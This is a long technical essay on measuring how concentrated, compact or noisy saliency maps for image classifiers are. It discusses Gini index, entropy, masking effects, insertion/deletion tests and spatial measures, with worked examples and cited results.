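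A map's original grid still matters after every map has been stretched to the same size. In Poppi and colleagues' results, Grad-CAM had an average Complexity (lower is more concentrated) of 15.65% with VGG-16 and between 22% and 26% with the five ResNet and ResNeXt networks. Each cell in VGG-16's 14-by-14 grid covers a quarter as much of the photograph as a ResNet cell. VGG-16 may rely on smaller regions, but its maps could also look more concentrated just because their cells are smaller.

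### Making maps coarser

Two maps with the same Gini index at full resolution can have different indices at a lower resolution. In the dog photograph, the tight blob and the same 100 pixels scattered at random both have an index of 0.99. If we average each map over 100 blocks of 10 by 10 pixels, the blob's index is still 0.99 when it fits exactly into one block, and 0.96 when it straddles four equally. The scattered pixels' index falls to about 0.52, because most blocks contain at least one of them.

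In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) found something similar in real maps. CLIP is a neural network that matches images with text, and it describes each image as a list of numbers. The researchers trained a simple model to predict that list from a brain scan of a person looking at the image, then did the same for four adversarially trained versions of CLIP. To make saliency maps, they masked patches between 3 and 65 pixels wide, measured how much this weakened the match between brain scan and image, and added up the results for all patch sizes.

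At full resolution, the scores barely differed between models. The average normalised entropy was between 0.986 and 0.991 for every model and every person, where 1 means a perfectly flat map. The average Gini index was about 0.23 for standard CLIP and between 0.23 and 0.28 for the adversarially trained versions, below the 0.33 that uniform random noise would get. An offset might be one reason for the low Gini values. The maps can contain negative values, because masking a patch can improve the match, and Bok and colleagues say only that they normalised the maps as in earlier work. If they subtracted the minimum, this would have raised every value in the map and lowered its Gini index.

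Bok and colleagues then shrank the maps by keeping only the largest value in each block. As they increased the block size, the entropy of the standard CLIP maps stayed fairly steady, while the entropy of the maps from adversarially trained versions fell. They concluded that the maps from the adversarially trained versions have more spatial structure.

Part of that gap may come from dividing by ln N, which is smaller for smaller maps. For a 224-by-224 map, normalised entropies of 0.991 and 0.986 mean that the effective number of pixels is about 91% and 86% of the total. A 7-by-7 map with the same two percentages would have normalised entropies of about 0.975 and 0.961, so the gap nearly triples although neither map has become more concentrated. The Gini index doesn't have this problem, and Bok and colleagues saw a similar divergence with it, so the effect is probably real. They also repeated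 the entropy analysis with block averages, in case keeping only the largest values had distorted the result, and the models still diverged.

### The dispute over sanity checks

Preprocessing also affects scores that compare two maps. The best-documented case is a disagreement about whether Integrated Gradients depends on what a network has learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output, and compared the new saliency map with the original after each step. A method passes if its map changes a lot. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when they used absolute values. When they kept the signs, it dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The same maps could therefore pass or fail depending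 on whether preprocessing kept the signs.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had already objected to an earlier version of this work. They co-invented Integrated Gradients, so they had a stake in the answer, but their argument is easy to check. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, and Integrated Gradients gives them a value of zero whatever the network's weights are. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation of absolute values. In a simulation with two unrelated lists of positive random numbers, setting the same half of the positions to zero in both lists raised the correlation above 0.8.

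With black pixels excluded, randomizing the output layer sharply reduced the correlation, but only to about 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly attributed the remaining correlation to Integrated Gradients multiplying both maps by the same image. Multiplying one image by two different sets of random numbers gives an average correlation of 0.42 between the two products. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero even with black pixels included.

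The fixed zeros also inflate the Gini index. If 80% of a map is zero, its Gini index is 0.8 plus a fifth of the index for the remaining pixels. Uniform random noise on those pixels would give the whole map an index of 0.87. At that proportion of zeros, a rise of 0.06 in the whole map, like the one in Chalasani and colleagues' digit experiment, would mean a rise of 0.3 among the pixels that can vary. Subtracting a baseline model's score, as they did, is sensible, but it doesn't make gains comparable between datasets with different amounts of black.

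Sundararajan and Taly also objected that scaling every map to run from 0 to 255 hides how large the attributions are. In Integrated Gradients, the values add up to the difference between the model's score for the image and its score for a black one. As they randomised the network, this sum approached zero, but the pictures stayed just as bright. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged that scaling hides this property, but replied that it wouldn't affect how people perceive the pictures. That is a fair defence if the test is about appearance. Concentration scores also ignore overall size, so a map of negligible attributions can have a high Gini index.

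Other similarity scores are sensitive to scale. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures patch by patch and gives 1 if they are identical. One of its factors is

(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of the first patch + variance of the second patch + C)

where C is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. As Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out, C depends on the possible range of the pixel values. For pictures that run from 0 to 1 it is usually 0.0009. Take two unrelated patches whose values have a standard deviation of 0.001. Their covariance is zero, but C is much larger than the variances, so this factor is 0.998 and the patches count as almost identical. If both patches are multiplied by 100, the factor is 0.04.

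Binder and colleagues dealt with scale by normalising each map by its second moment, the average of its squared values. The randomisation test still favoured methods that produce noisy maps, because unrelated noise has no covariance and so gives a very low SSIM after the weights are randomised, which counts as a good result. Guided Backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on this test, but clearly better when Binder and colleagues blurred the most salient regions of a photograph and measured the effect on the classifier. They concluded that the randomisation test can show whether a method responds to the weights at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that do.

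Similarity scores can also disagree when the preprocessing is the same. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with and without multiplying by the image. After randomisation, the SSIM was almost half as high without the multiplication, while the rank correlation was near zero for both versions. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests a different attribution method on VGG-16. Randomising the final layers changed only the SSIM, not the rank correlation or a score based on edge direction, even though the rank correlation used signed values.

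### A protocol for a fair comparison

These maps can still be compared. Most of the problems go away if researchers score the numbers behind a heatmap instead of the heatmap image, and put all the maps on the same grid.

1. Use the same images for every method, and explain the same class score each time. Save the raw attributions as decimal numbers, before any clipping, colouring or stretching.
2. Decide whether the question is about all influence or only support for the class, and use absolute values or the positive part accordingly. For all influence, Grad-CAM needs its negative values back, so save the grid before the method removes them. Combine the colour channels by the same rule for every method that has them.
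3. Don't clip the values, and don't apply min-max scaling. The Gini index and the entropy already adjust for the map's total. Report that total separately if it has a meaning, as it does for Integrated Gradients.
4. Shrink the detailed maps to the coarsest grid in the comparison by adding up the values in each block. To compare a gradient map with a 7-by-7 Grad-CAM map, add up blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. Remove the signs first, or neighbouring values will cancel. Stretching the Grad-CAM map instead would not give it any real detail.
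5. Report the Gini index and the effective number of pixels as a share of all pixels. If the maps have enough detail, repeat this on several finer grids. A method that is more concentrated on one grid may be less concentrated on another.
6. Put random maps through the same steps. Uniform noise has a Gini index of about 0.33 at full resolution but only about 0.01 after shrinking from 224 by 224 to 7 by 7, so each grid needs its own baseline.
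7. Compare the methods image by image, then repeat the comparison with the other reasonable choices of sign and channel rule. If the ranking changes, report both results and say which choice caused it.

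## What happens to the scores when only the most salient pixels are kept?

Researchers often keep only the brightest pixels of a saliency map, such as the top 10%, before they display or score it. This is top-k masking, and it can mean three different operations:

- Set all the other pixels to zero and score the whole map.
- Throw the other pixels away and score only the survivors.
- Hide the other pixels in the photograph itself and run the model on what remains.

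Setting the less salient pixels to zero raises the Gini index of almost any saliency map, while computing the index over only the kept pixels usually lowers it. Masking the photograph doesn't measure how concentrated the map is.

### Zeroing pixels or dropping them

The ten-pixel stepped map (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 20) has a Gini index of 0.595. If we keep its three brightest pixels and set the other seven to zero, the index rises to 0.80. If we drop those seven and score only 4, 8 and 20, it falls to 0.33.

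A short formula connects the two results. In the Gini index, a pixel's weight depends on how many pixels are brighter than it, divided by the size of the map. Masking doesn't change how many pixels are brighter than a given survivor, and the zeros add nothing to the sum. The only difference is that the whole-map score divides by all N pixels, while the survivors' score divides by the number kept. If q is the share of pixels kept, each weight in the whole map is q times the corresponding weight among the survivors. The Gini index is one minus twice the weighted sum, so

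Gini index of the whole masked map = 1 − q × (1 − Gini index of the survivors)

For the stepped map this gives 1 − 0.3 × (1 − 0.33) = 0.80. *Semiparametric inference on Gini indices of two semicontinuous populations* (Yuan, Li and Wu, 2021) gives an equivalent formula for data with many zeros, such as hospital charges when most patients never went to hospital.

The index of the kept pixels can't be negative, so the masked map's index can't be lower than 1 − q. Keeping 10% of the pixels guarantees a score of at least 0.9, whatever the map looks like. Uniform random noise rises from 0.33 to 0.90. If we keep only 1%, noise scores 0.99, the same as the tight blob on the dog photograph. The blob with speckle rises from 0.44 to 0.99, because masking removes the speckle that had lowered its score.

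Masking also shrinks the differences between maps. With 10% of the pixels kept, a difference of 0.06 between two maps' kept pixels becomes a difference of 0.006 between the whole maps.

Entropy is the same whether we zero the other pixels or drop them, because a pixel with value zero contributes nothing to it. Keeping a fraction q of the N pixels lowers the maximum entropy from ln N to ln(qN). For a 224 by 224 map, keeping 10% lowers it from 10.82 to 8.52 nats, so some of the apparent gain in concentration is automatic here too.

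The ambiguity returns if we divide the effective number of pixels by the size of the map, because the size could mean all ten original pixels or only the three kept. Masking the stepped map to three pixels lowers the effective number from 4.96 to 2.46. As a share of the original ten pixels, this is a drop from 50% to 25%, so the map looks more concentrated. But 2.46 is 82% of the three pixels kept, so the saliency looks almost evenly spread among them.

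Zeroing the faint pixels raises the whole-map Gini score because it increases their contrast with the bright ones, but dropping them lowers the survivors' score because the bright pixels are then compared only with one another. The whole-map score is the survivors' score recalculated after adding seven zeros to the same three values. Each added zero makes those values count as more concentrated, as the Babies test of Hurley and Rickard requires.

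The survivors' index can rise before it falls as pixels are dropped. The peaked map in the table has nine values of 1 and one of 16. Dropping five of the ones raises its survivors' index from 0.54 to 0.60, and dropping more lowers it.

| Pixels kept | Lowest possible whole-map Gini | Stepped map, whole | Stepped map, survivors | Peaked map, whole | Peaked map, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
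| 10 | 0 | 0.595 | 0.595 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.668 | 0.586 | 0.657 | 0.571 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.700 | 0.571 | 0.709 | 0.584 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.751 | 0.503 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.867 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.843 | 0.214 | 0.888 | 0.441 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |

When both maps keep the same number of pixels, the whole-map and survivors' scores always rank them in the same order, but that order can depend on how many pixels are kept. The stepped map is more concentrated when eight or more pixels are kept, and the peaked map is more concentrated when two to seven are kept. Scoring only the top 30% of pixels would therefore give the opposite ranking from scoring the full maps.

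Masking can even lower Gomez and colleagues' Sparsity score, which drops slightly for the stepped map, from 6.33 to 6.25. The score's min-max scaling subtracts the map's minimum from every pixel. Masking changes that minimum from the background value of 1 to 0, so the remaining pixels keep the extra 1.

### A fixed share or a fixed threshold

Another option is to keep every pixel whose value is at least a set fraction of the map's maximum, such as 20%. Unlike keeping a fixed share of the pixels, this lets the number kept vary from map to map, and a single extreme pixel can change that number drastically.

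Suppose one of the tight blob's 100 pixels has the value 10 instead of 1. The threshold is now 2, so only that pixel remains, and the effective number of pixels falls from about 88 to 1. Keeping the top 1% would have preserved the whole blob. With uniform noise, thresholding keeps too many pixels, since a threshold of half the maximum keeps about half of the map.

After thresholding, the Gini index mostly reflects q, the share of pixels that passed the threshold. If the threshold is half the maximum, no remaining pixel can be more than twice as bright as another, so the index among those pixels is at most about 0.17. By the formula above, the whole-map index must then lie between 1 − q and about 1 − 0.83q. Reporting q directly would be simpler.

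That share is a crude concentration score, but it depends heavily on the threshold. In the stepped map, three pixels remain at a threshold of 20% of the maximum, and only one remains at 50%. Hurley and Rickard similarly objected that counting the values above a fixed cutoff means little unless the cutoff is well chosen.

Another option is to keep the brightest pixels until they hold a set share of the map's total. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) appears to do this when it compares the top 15% of "attribution mass" with object outlines. The number of pixels needed then measures concentration. The tight blob reaches half its total with 50 pixels, while the speckled version needs about 2,300. A threshold of half the maximum would keep the same 100 pixels in both maps.

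### Ties and zeros

Keeping five pixels of the stepped map means choosing one of six pixels with the value 1. The choice doesn't affect the Gini index or the entropy, but it changes which part of the picture is highlighted, and therefore the map's compactness and localisation. Some programs avoid the choice by keeping every pixel at least as bright as the fifth brightest, which on this map means keeping all ten.

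Ties are common in enlarged Grad-CAM maps. If each cell of a 7-by-7 grid becomes 1,024 equal pixels, the top 10% of the enlarged map is about 5,018 pixels, or 4.9 cells. The mask then keeps only part of the fifth cell, and which part depends on how the sorting software orders tied pixels. Masking the original grid and keeping whole cells is better.

When a map has fewer nonzero pixels than the mask keeps, the survivors' score depends on whether zeros count. The top 10% of the tight blob's map is 1,000 pixels, but only 100 of them are nonzero. If we count the 900 zeros as survivors, the survivors' Gini index is 0.9. If the software drops them, the index is 0. The whole-map index is 0.99 in both cases, because the share of pixels kept also falls from 10% to 1%, which offsets the drop in the survivors' index. Papers that score survivors should therefore say whether they count zeros.

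### Masking the photograph

Applying the mask to the photograph tests whether the highlighted pixels are enough for the model to recognise the object. The result is a class probability, which may change greatly with k.

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) dealt with this by covering the whole range of k. Their insertion test starts with a heavily blurred photograph and restores the pixels from most to least salient. Their deletion test starts with the original and replaces the pixels with a constant colour in the same order. Both tests record the class probability along the way, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. A good map should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

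Suppose we delete a photograph one fifth at a time, and the probability of "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. The area under this curve is 0.24. A map that ranked some of the background above the dog might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, for an area of 0.45.

Because both tests use only the order of the pixels, squaring every value in the stepped map would not affect either score. (With a threshold of 20% of the maximum, it would leave one surviving pixel instead of three.)

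The score also depends on how much of the curve it includes. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, though most use them all. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) argues that the first few steps largely decide the result even over the full range. Two maps with the same area under the curve can therefore behave quite differently at the k of interest.

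*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) tested one method with grids of several sizes and found that sharper maps tended to score better on deletion, and more spread-out maps on insertion. This is consistent with the point about ranking, because changing the grid also changes the pixels' ranking.

The same paper prefers deletion because the first steps of deletion stay close to the original photograph, whereas the paper's version of insertion starts from a black image. But when Gomez and colleagues gradually blacked out 100 bird photographs, they found that masking 40% of a photograph was enough to move a ResNet-50's internal representation of it far from those of intact photographs. Blurring seemed to move the representations less.

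When two models are compared, one may be more confident than the other on every image, which changes the area under its curve even if the maps are equally good. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore rescales each average curve by its own highest and lowest values before computing the area.

### What the shape of a mask gives away

The outline of a mask can add information to an image. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that if the first pixels restored to a plain background form an oval, the classifier may label it a balloon. They used a blurred background for insertion partly to avoid sharp edges. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

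Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much a mask reveals about an image's class. They turned saliency maps for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, into black-and-white masks that showed only which pixels ranked highest. They then trained a new classifier on the masks alone. Its accuracy reached almost 80% for one saliency method, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full photographs.

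This matters most for tests that retrain the model on masked images. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and a good saliency map marks the object. Deleting the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side, so a retrained model can answer correctly by finding the hole. Accuracy stays high, which makes it look as if the deleted pixels didn't matter.

Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another:

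information about the class in the masked image = what the remaining pixels add to the mask + what the mask reveals by itself − what the mask would still add to the masked image

If the removed pixels all have one obvious colour, the mask is visible in the masked image. The last term is then zero, and everything the mask reveals counts towards the result. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to spot the replaced pixels, and it made almost no mistakes when they were all filled with the same colour.

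A method called ROAD makes the holes harder to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise. The four direct neighbours each get a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones get 1/12. Where neighbours are also missing, the software solves for all the missing pixels together.

The choice of fill strongly affected which methods scored best. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods by removing the most salient pixels first, then again with the least salient first. The correlation between the two rankings was about zero when the removed pixels were filled with a constant. Filling them with neighbour averages raised it to about 0.6, with or without retraining. With the constant fill, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over noisy copies of the image was the worst of four related methods in one order and the best in the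 other, but with neighbour averages it was the best in both.

Rong and colleagues trained a new classifier to use the mask, so their 80% result doesn't show that an ordinary classifier uses it. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) provide better evidence in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They covered objects in photographs with masks of exactly the same shape and classified the results with a ResNet-50 that they had not retrained. Then they cut each mask into quarters and swapped the quarters diagonally, which kept the area and colour but destroyed the outline.

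The swapped quarters also uncovered parts of the object, which alone could change accuracy. To control for this, Balasubramanian and Feizi compared black and grey masks with their own method, layer masking, which makes the network process only the visible region. The comparison suggested that the ResNet-50 was using the outlines of black and grey masks, especially for objects with distinctive shapes, such as sunglasses and obelisks. Colour probably helped too, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks are often grey.

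Scattered masks cause a different problem, which could affect any comparison between a speckled map and a smooth one. Balasubramanian and Feizi ran a deletion test in which they removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A lower area should mean that the more important patches were removed first. With black patches, the area was 0.181 for random order and 0.340 for most salient first, so random order scored much better than the saliency map.

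They attribute this to the pattern of the holes. Black squares scattered over a photograph look like a maze or a crossword, while the most salient patches tend to be close together. With layer masking, the scores reversed to the expected order, with 0.577 for random and 0.484 for most salient first. Black masks also gave the expected order when the patches were irregular superpixels instead of squares. A speckled gradient map could therefore do well on a deletion test partly because its holes disrupt the network's predictions, even if it highlights the wrong pixels.

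Choosing masks without looking at the image or its label rules out leakage entirely. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) does this and also matches the training images to the masked test images. But this method can't be used to test top-k masks, because they come from the saliency map, which depends on the image.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* still uses ROAD as a check, alongside the usual insertion and deletion scores. When the most salient pixels are removed first, its new method scores 0.001 to 0.003 worse than a rival on two of three networks. The scores vary by up to 0.003 between random seeds, so gaps this small are weak evidence that either method is better.

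### Reporting a curve

One value of k is not enough for any of these operations. For concentration, I'd plot the share of the map's total in its brightest k% of pixels, for every k from 0 to 100. This curve requires no zeroing or dropping, and both Gini scores can be calculated from it at any k. It also shows where the ranking of two maps reverses. If you need a table instead, values at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% should cover most uses.

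A paper that reports the Gini index of a masked map should also report the share of pixels kept and the index of those pixels alone. If a mask keeps 10% of the pixels, for example, the masked map will score at least 0.90 whatever values those pixels have. A score of 0.93 then means that the kept pixels alone have an index of 0.3, slightly less than that of unmasked random noise.

A paper that uses masked photographs should report the whole insertion or deletion curve, the fill colour or blur, and a curve for pixels inserted or deleted in random order. The random curve can be hard to beat. In one set of insertion results in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, a random baseline scored 0.233 and beat occlusion, which scored 0.154. Occlusion is an established method that covers one part of the image at a time.

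Removing pixels in random order scatters the holes, so it isn't a fair baseline for a map that marks one compact region. Swapping the quarters of each mask, as Balasubramanian and Feizi did, gives a second baseline that hides the same area with far less scattering. If the original mask lowers the class probability no more than the rearranged one does, the test gives little evidence that the map found the right pixels.

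## What do concentration scores miss about where the pixels lie?

If we shuffle the pixels of a saliency map, its Gini index and entropy stay the same. The Gini index sorts the values, which discards their order. Entropy sums one term per pixel, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. The top-10% share and the ratio of maximum to mean also ignore position.

Shuffling a map's pixels doesn't change any of these scores, so they can't measure properties that depend on where the pixels lie. The tight blob on the dog photograph and its scattered version both have a Gini index of 0.99, so the index can't detect compactness or noise. It can't detect edge sharpness either. In the blurred blob, the largest difference between side-by-side pixels is 0.2. Shuffling that map puts pixels with the value 1 next to black ones, which raises the largest difference to 1 but leaves the Gini index unchanged.

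Adding speckle to the tight blob's map lowers its Gini index from 0.99 to 0.44, but only because the speckle adds value all over the map. A perfectly smooth background with the same total would lower the index further, to about 0.17.

An orderly map can also get a poor score. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes two saliency maps for an aerial image labelled "forest". One marked most of the image and was easy to read, but its Gini index was 0.08. The other came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. It was compact but misleading, and scored 0.47.

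Bok and colleagues shrank maps before scoring them, which makes the scores depend partly on position. The other option is a measure that includes position from the start.

### Measures of compactness

The most direct measure is the spread around the map's centre of mass. If pixel i holds the share pᵢ of the map's total value,

centre = Σᵢ pᵢ × (position of pixel i)

spread² = Σᵢ pᵢ × (distance from pixel i to the centre)²

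*Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (2024) computes this variance for text-to-image models, on maps that link each word of a prompt to parts of the picture. In its example, the map for "snowboard" was more spread out when the model failed to draw one. In the dog photograph, the spread is about 4 pixels for the tight blob and 41 for the scattered pixels.

Spread works well when there is one object. If we cut the tight blob in half and put the halves on two dogs 60 pixels apart, the spread rises to about 30 pixels and the centre lies on the empty ground between the dogs. Faint values far from the centre also add a lot to the spread, because the formula squares the distance. When the dog is in the middle of the photograph, adding the speckle raises the spread from 4 pixels to about 37.

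Counting connected regions handles two dogs better. The software keeps the pixels above a threshold, groups those that touch, and counts the groups. *The Impact of Visual Appearance on User Response in Online Display Advertising* (2012) did this with a different kind of saliency map, one that marks the parts of an advertisement that stand out. A related score, which *BSC-Net* (2026) uses for outlines of blood vessels, is

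largest-region share = pixels in the largest region / all pixels kept

The tight blob is one region with a share of 100%. The scattered pixels form about 96 regions, and the largest has only two or three pixels.

A saliency map can be connected without being compact. For example, a map that correctly follows a long, branching blood vessel is a single region with a large spread. *SSplain* (2025), which explains diagnoses of an eye disease in premature babies, restores the pixels of a retinal image in stages. At each stage, it compares the largest connected piece in the partly restored image with the largest one in the full image.

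The result depends on the threshold and on which pixels count as touching. For example, the brightest half of the pixels in a 100 by 100 map of pure noise form hundreds of regions if only pixels that share a side count as touching. If pixels that meet at a corner also count, nearly all of them form one region, so the noise looks almost fully connected.

*READ* (2026), which explains video classifiers, reports both concentration and "contiguity", the fraction of selected cells with at least one selected neighbour. Half of its attribution lies in 1.9–2.8% of the cells, and its contiguity is the highest of the methods it compares. But a fixed map of the centre of the frame, which depends on neither the video nor the model, has a contiguity of 1.00, and so would fifty separate pairs of adjacent cells.

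Moran's I needs no threshold. It measures whether neighbouring pixels have similar values. If aᵢ is the value of pixel i and ā is the average,

I = (N / W) × Σ (aᵢ − ā)(aⱼ − ā) / Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)²

The first sum runs over all pairs of neighbours, counted in both directions, and W is the number of such pairs. Moran's I is near 1 when similar values cluster together and near 0 when values are placed at random. The tight blob scores 0.91 and the scattered pixels score about 0. *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (2026) shuffles the attribution values many times and recomputes Moran's I each time to show how high it gets by chance. That baseline would be useful for any measure in this section.

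*Fluoroformer* (2024) uses Moran's I for heatmaps of tissue samples, on the assumption that neighbouring patches of tissue are often alike and should get similar values. That is reasonable for tissue, but Moran's I is higher for blurrier maps. Blurring the tight blob raises it from 0.91 to 0.99, and smoothly stretching a coarse Grad-CAM grid to the size of a photograph would have a similar effect. Masking the map first is also a mistake. *TopoLM* (2024), which studies a language model whose units are arranged on a grid, warns that thresholding creates patches of zeros that inflate Moran's I.

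*Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) combines two measures to sort maps into four types: region, boundary, spread and scatter. The first is the share of the map's value on the border of its highlighted areas. It depends on size as well as shape, since a flat 10-by-10 square has 36% of its value on its border and a 4-by-4 square has 75%. The second is local entropy, which is each patch's entropy divided by the maximum for that patch, averaged over all patches. A perfectly flat highlight gets the maximum of 1 and uniform noise in a 10-by-10 patch gets about 0.96, although the paper treats high local entropy as a sign of scatter or noise.

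### Measures of edges and noise

Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between all side-by-side pixels, horizontally and vertically. The variance of the Laplacian, a standard blur test, starts from this quantity at each pixel:

Laplacian = left + right + upper + lower neighbour − 4 × the pixel itself

The Laplacian is zero in flat areas and on steady slopes, and large wherever the values change abruptly. The test takes its variance over the whole map.

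A noise estimator tries to ignore edges and respond only to irregular variation. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, adapted one from image processing that uses this grid of weights:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| −2 | 4 | −2 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |

At each pixel, the software multiplies the surrounding 3-by-3 square by these weights and adds up the products. The sum is zero on a flat area, on a steady slope and along a straight horizontal or vertical edge. The noise variance is the average of the squared sums, divided by 36. (The squared weights add up to 36, so for independent noise the division gives back the noise's own variance.)

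These are the results for the dog maps:

| Measure | Tight blob | Scattered pixels | Blurred blob | Blob with speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Total variation | 40 | about 390 | 40 | about 700 |
| Variance of the Laplacian | 0.0088 | about 0.20 | 0.0003 | about 0.025 |
| Estimated noise variance | 0.00005 | about 0.01 | 0.00000007 | about 0.0009 |

Total variation is low for smooth maps, and lowest for a blank one. It can't detect blur here, because blurring replaces one step of 1 with five steps of 0.2, which add up to the same amount. It also depends on scale. The speckled map has a higher total variation than the scattered pixels, but dividing by each map's total value reverses the order. The speckled map then scores about 1.2 and the scattered pixels 3.9. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) uses total variation to measure noise in saliency maps, after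 removing each map's average and scale. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) uses it to measure how complex photographs are.

The variance of the Laplacian does detect blur, falling by a factor of about 29. But it also rises with noise, so it ranks the scattered pixels as the sharpest of the four maps. It suits repeated pictures of the same scene, such as a microscope's view during focusing. *Solar image quality assessment* (2024) uses it on photographs of the Sun, which nearly always show the same plain disk, and notes that even sunspots can affect the result. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) uses it to look for excessive detail in generated images. Two saliency maps rarely have the same content, so a higher value could mean crisper borders, more borders or more noise.

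The noise estimator does best on this example, estimating the speckle's variance as 0.0009 when the true value is 0.00083. But it can't distinguish isolated bright pixels that are errors from ones the model used.

A Fourier transform can also split a map into slow and rapid changes across the image. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found far more of the rapid changes in maps from methods that use the network's gradients than in those from methods that only query the model. Noise may explain much of this difference, but crisp edges also count as rapid changes, and methods that query the model often work with coarse patches.

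### Compressed file size

Compressed files are larger when neighbouring pixels are hard to predict from one another. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) used compressed file size to compare LRP with two older methods, over 5,040 images from each of three datasets. On ImageNet, the average heatmap took 154 kB as a PNG file for LRP, 164 kB for deconvolution and 177 kB for gradient-based sensitivity. As JPEG files, the same heatmaps took 13, 18 and 22 kB. The order was the same in both formats, but LRP's files were 13% smaller than sensitivity's as PNGs and 41% smaller as JPEGs.

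Clean edges also make a JPEG file larger, because JPEG describes an image as a sum of waves and a hard edge needs many fine ones. *SketchXplain* (2026), which turns explanations into line drawings, rejected ordinary JPEG for this reason and used JPEG XL, a newer format, together with local entropy. File size is a reasonable measure of how busy a picture is, but it doesn't separate noise from legitimate detail.

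### Does low noise go with high concentration?

Myana and colleagues compared five complexity and concentration measures with two noise scores they had introduced, using six saliency methods on six image classifiers. They also invented one of the methods, Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), which came first on both noise scores for every classifier.

Like Integrated Gradients, ERIG fades the image in from black. At each step it divides the change in the class score among the inputs, and the weight of input i is

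wᵢ = exp(gᵢ² / τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ² / τ)

where gᵢ is the gradient at that input and τ is a setting that controls how evenly the weights are spread. A small τ gives nearly everything to a few inputs, and a large τ gives them all nearly the same. The main experiments use τ = 3.

The other methods are Integrated Gradients (IG), SmoothGrad and three variants of IG. Of the variants, IDGI weights inputs by their squared gradients, Blur IG starts from a blurred image, and Guided IG chooses a path that avoids large gradients.

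The first noise score, LINV-C, is minus the base-10 logarithm of the noise variance described above, so a higher score means less noise. The second, LINV-P, cuts the map into patches and finds patterns they share. It removes the strongest patterns one at a time until the remaining variation looks like random noise, then measures that variation.

The results for two of the classifiers, a convolutional network and a transformer, show the main pattern:

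| Classifier and method | LINV-C (higher = less noise) | Normalised entropy (lower = more concentrated) | Grey-level entropy, bits | JPEG size / raw size | JPEG error | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101: IG | 6.6 | 0.9976 | 5.9 | 0.40 | 3.3 | 0.70 |
| ResNet101: IDGI | 9.4 | 0.8910 | 4.5 | 0.28 | 2.7 | 0.83 |
| ResNet101: Blur IG | 6.6 | 0.9978 | 5.7 | 0.39 | 3.3 | 0.73 |
| ResNet101: Guided IG | 8.0 | 0.9980 | 4.6 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 0.80 |
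| ResNet101: SmoothGrad | 10.1 | 0.9968 | 6.7 | 0.49 | 3.7 | 0.60 |
| ResNet101: ERIG | 16.8 | 0.8748 | 4.2 | 0.27 | 2.6 | 0.75 |
| ViT-Base: IG | 7.2 | 0.9979 | 6.0 | 0.39 | 3.3 | 0.70 |
| ViT-Base: IDGI | 10.2 | 0.9207 | 3.1 | 0.15 | 1.9 | 0.93 |
| ViT-Base: Blur IG | 8.0 | 0.9979 | 5.9 | 0.38 | 3.3 | 0.70 |
| ViT-Base: Guided IG | 8.0 | 0.9982 | 4.5 | 0.30 | 2.9 | 0.82 |
| ViT-Base: SmoothGrad | 9.3 | 0.9976 | 6.4 | 0.42 | 3.4 | 0.65 |
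| ViT-Base: ERIG | 19.3 | 0.8234 | 2.5 | 0.13 | 1.6 | 0.84 |

(JPEG error is the difference between the heatmap and its compressed copy. Lower values mean a simpler picture in all three columns between entropy and Gini.)

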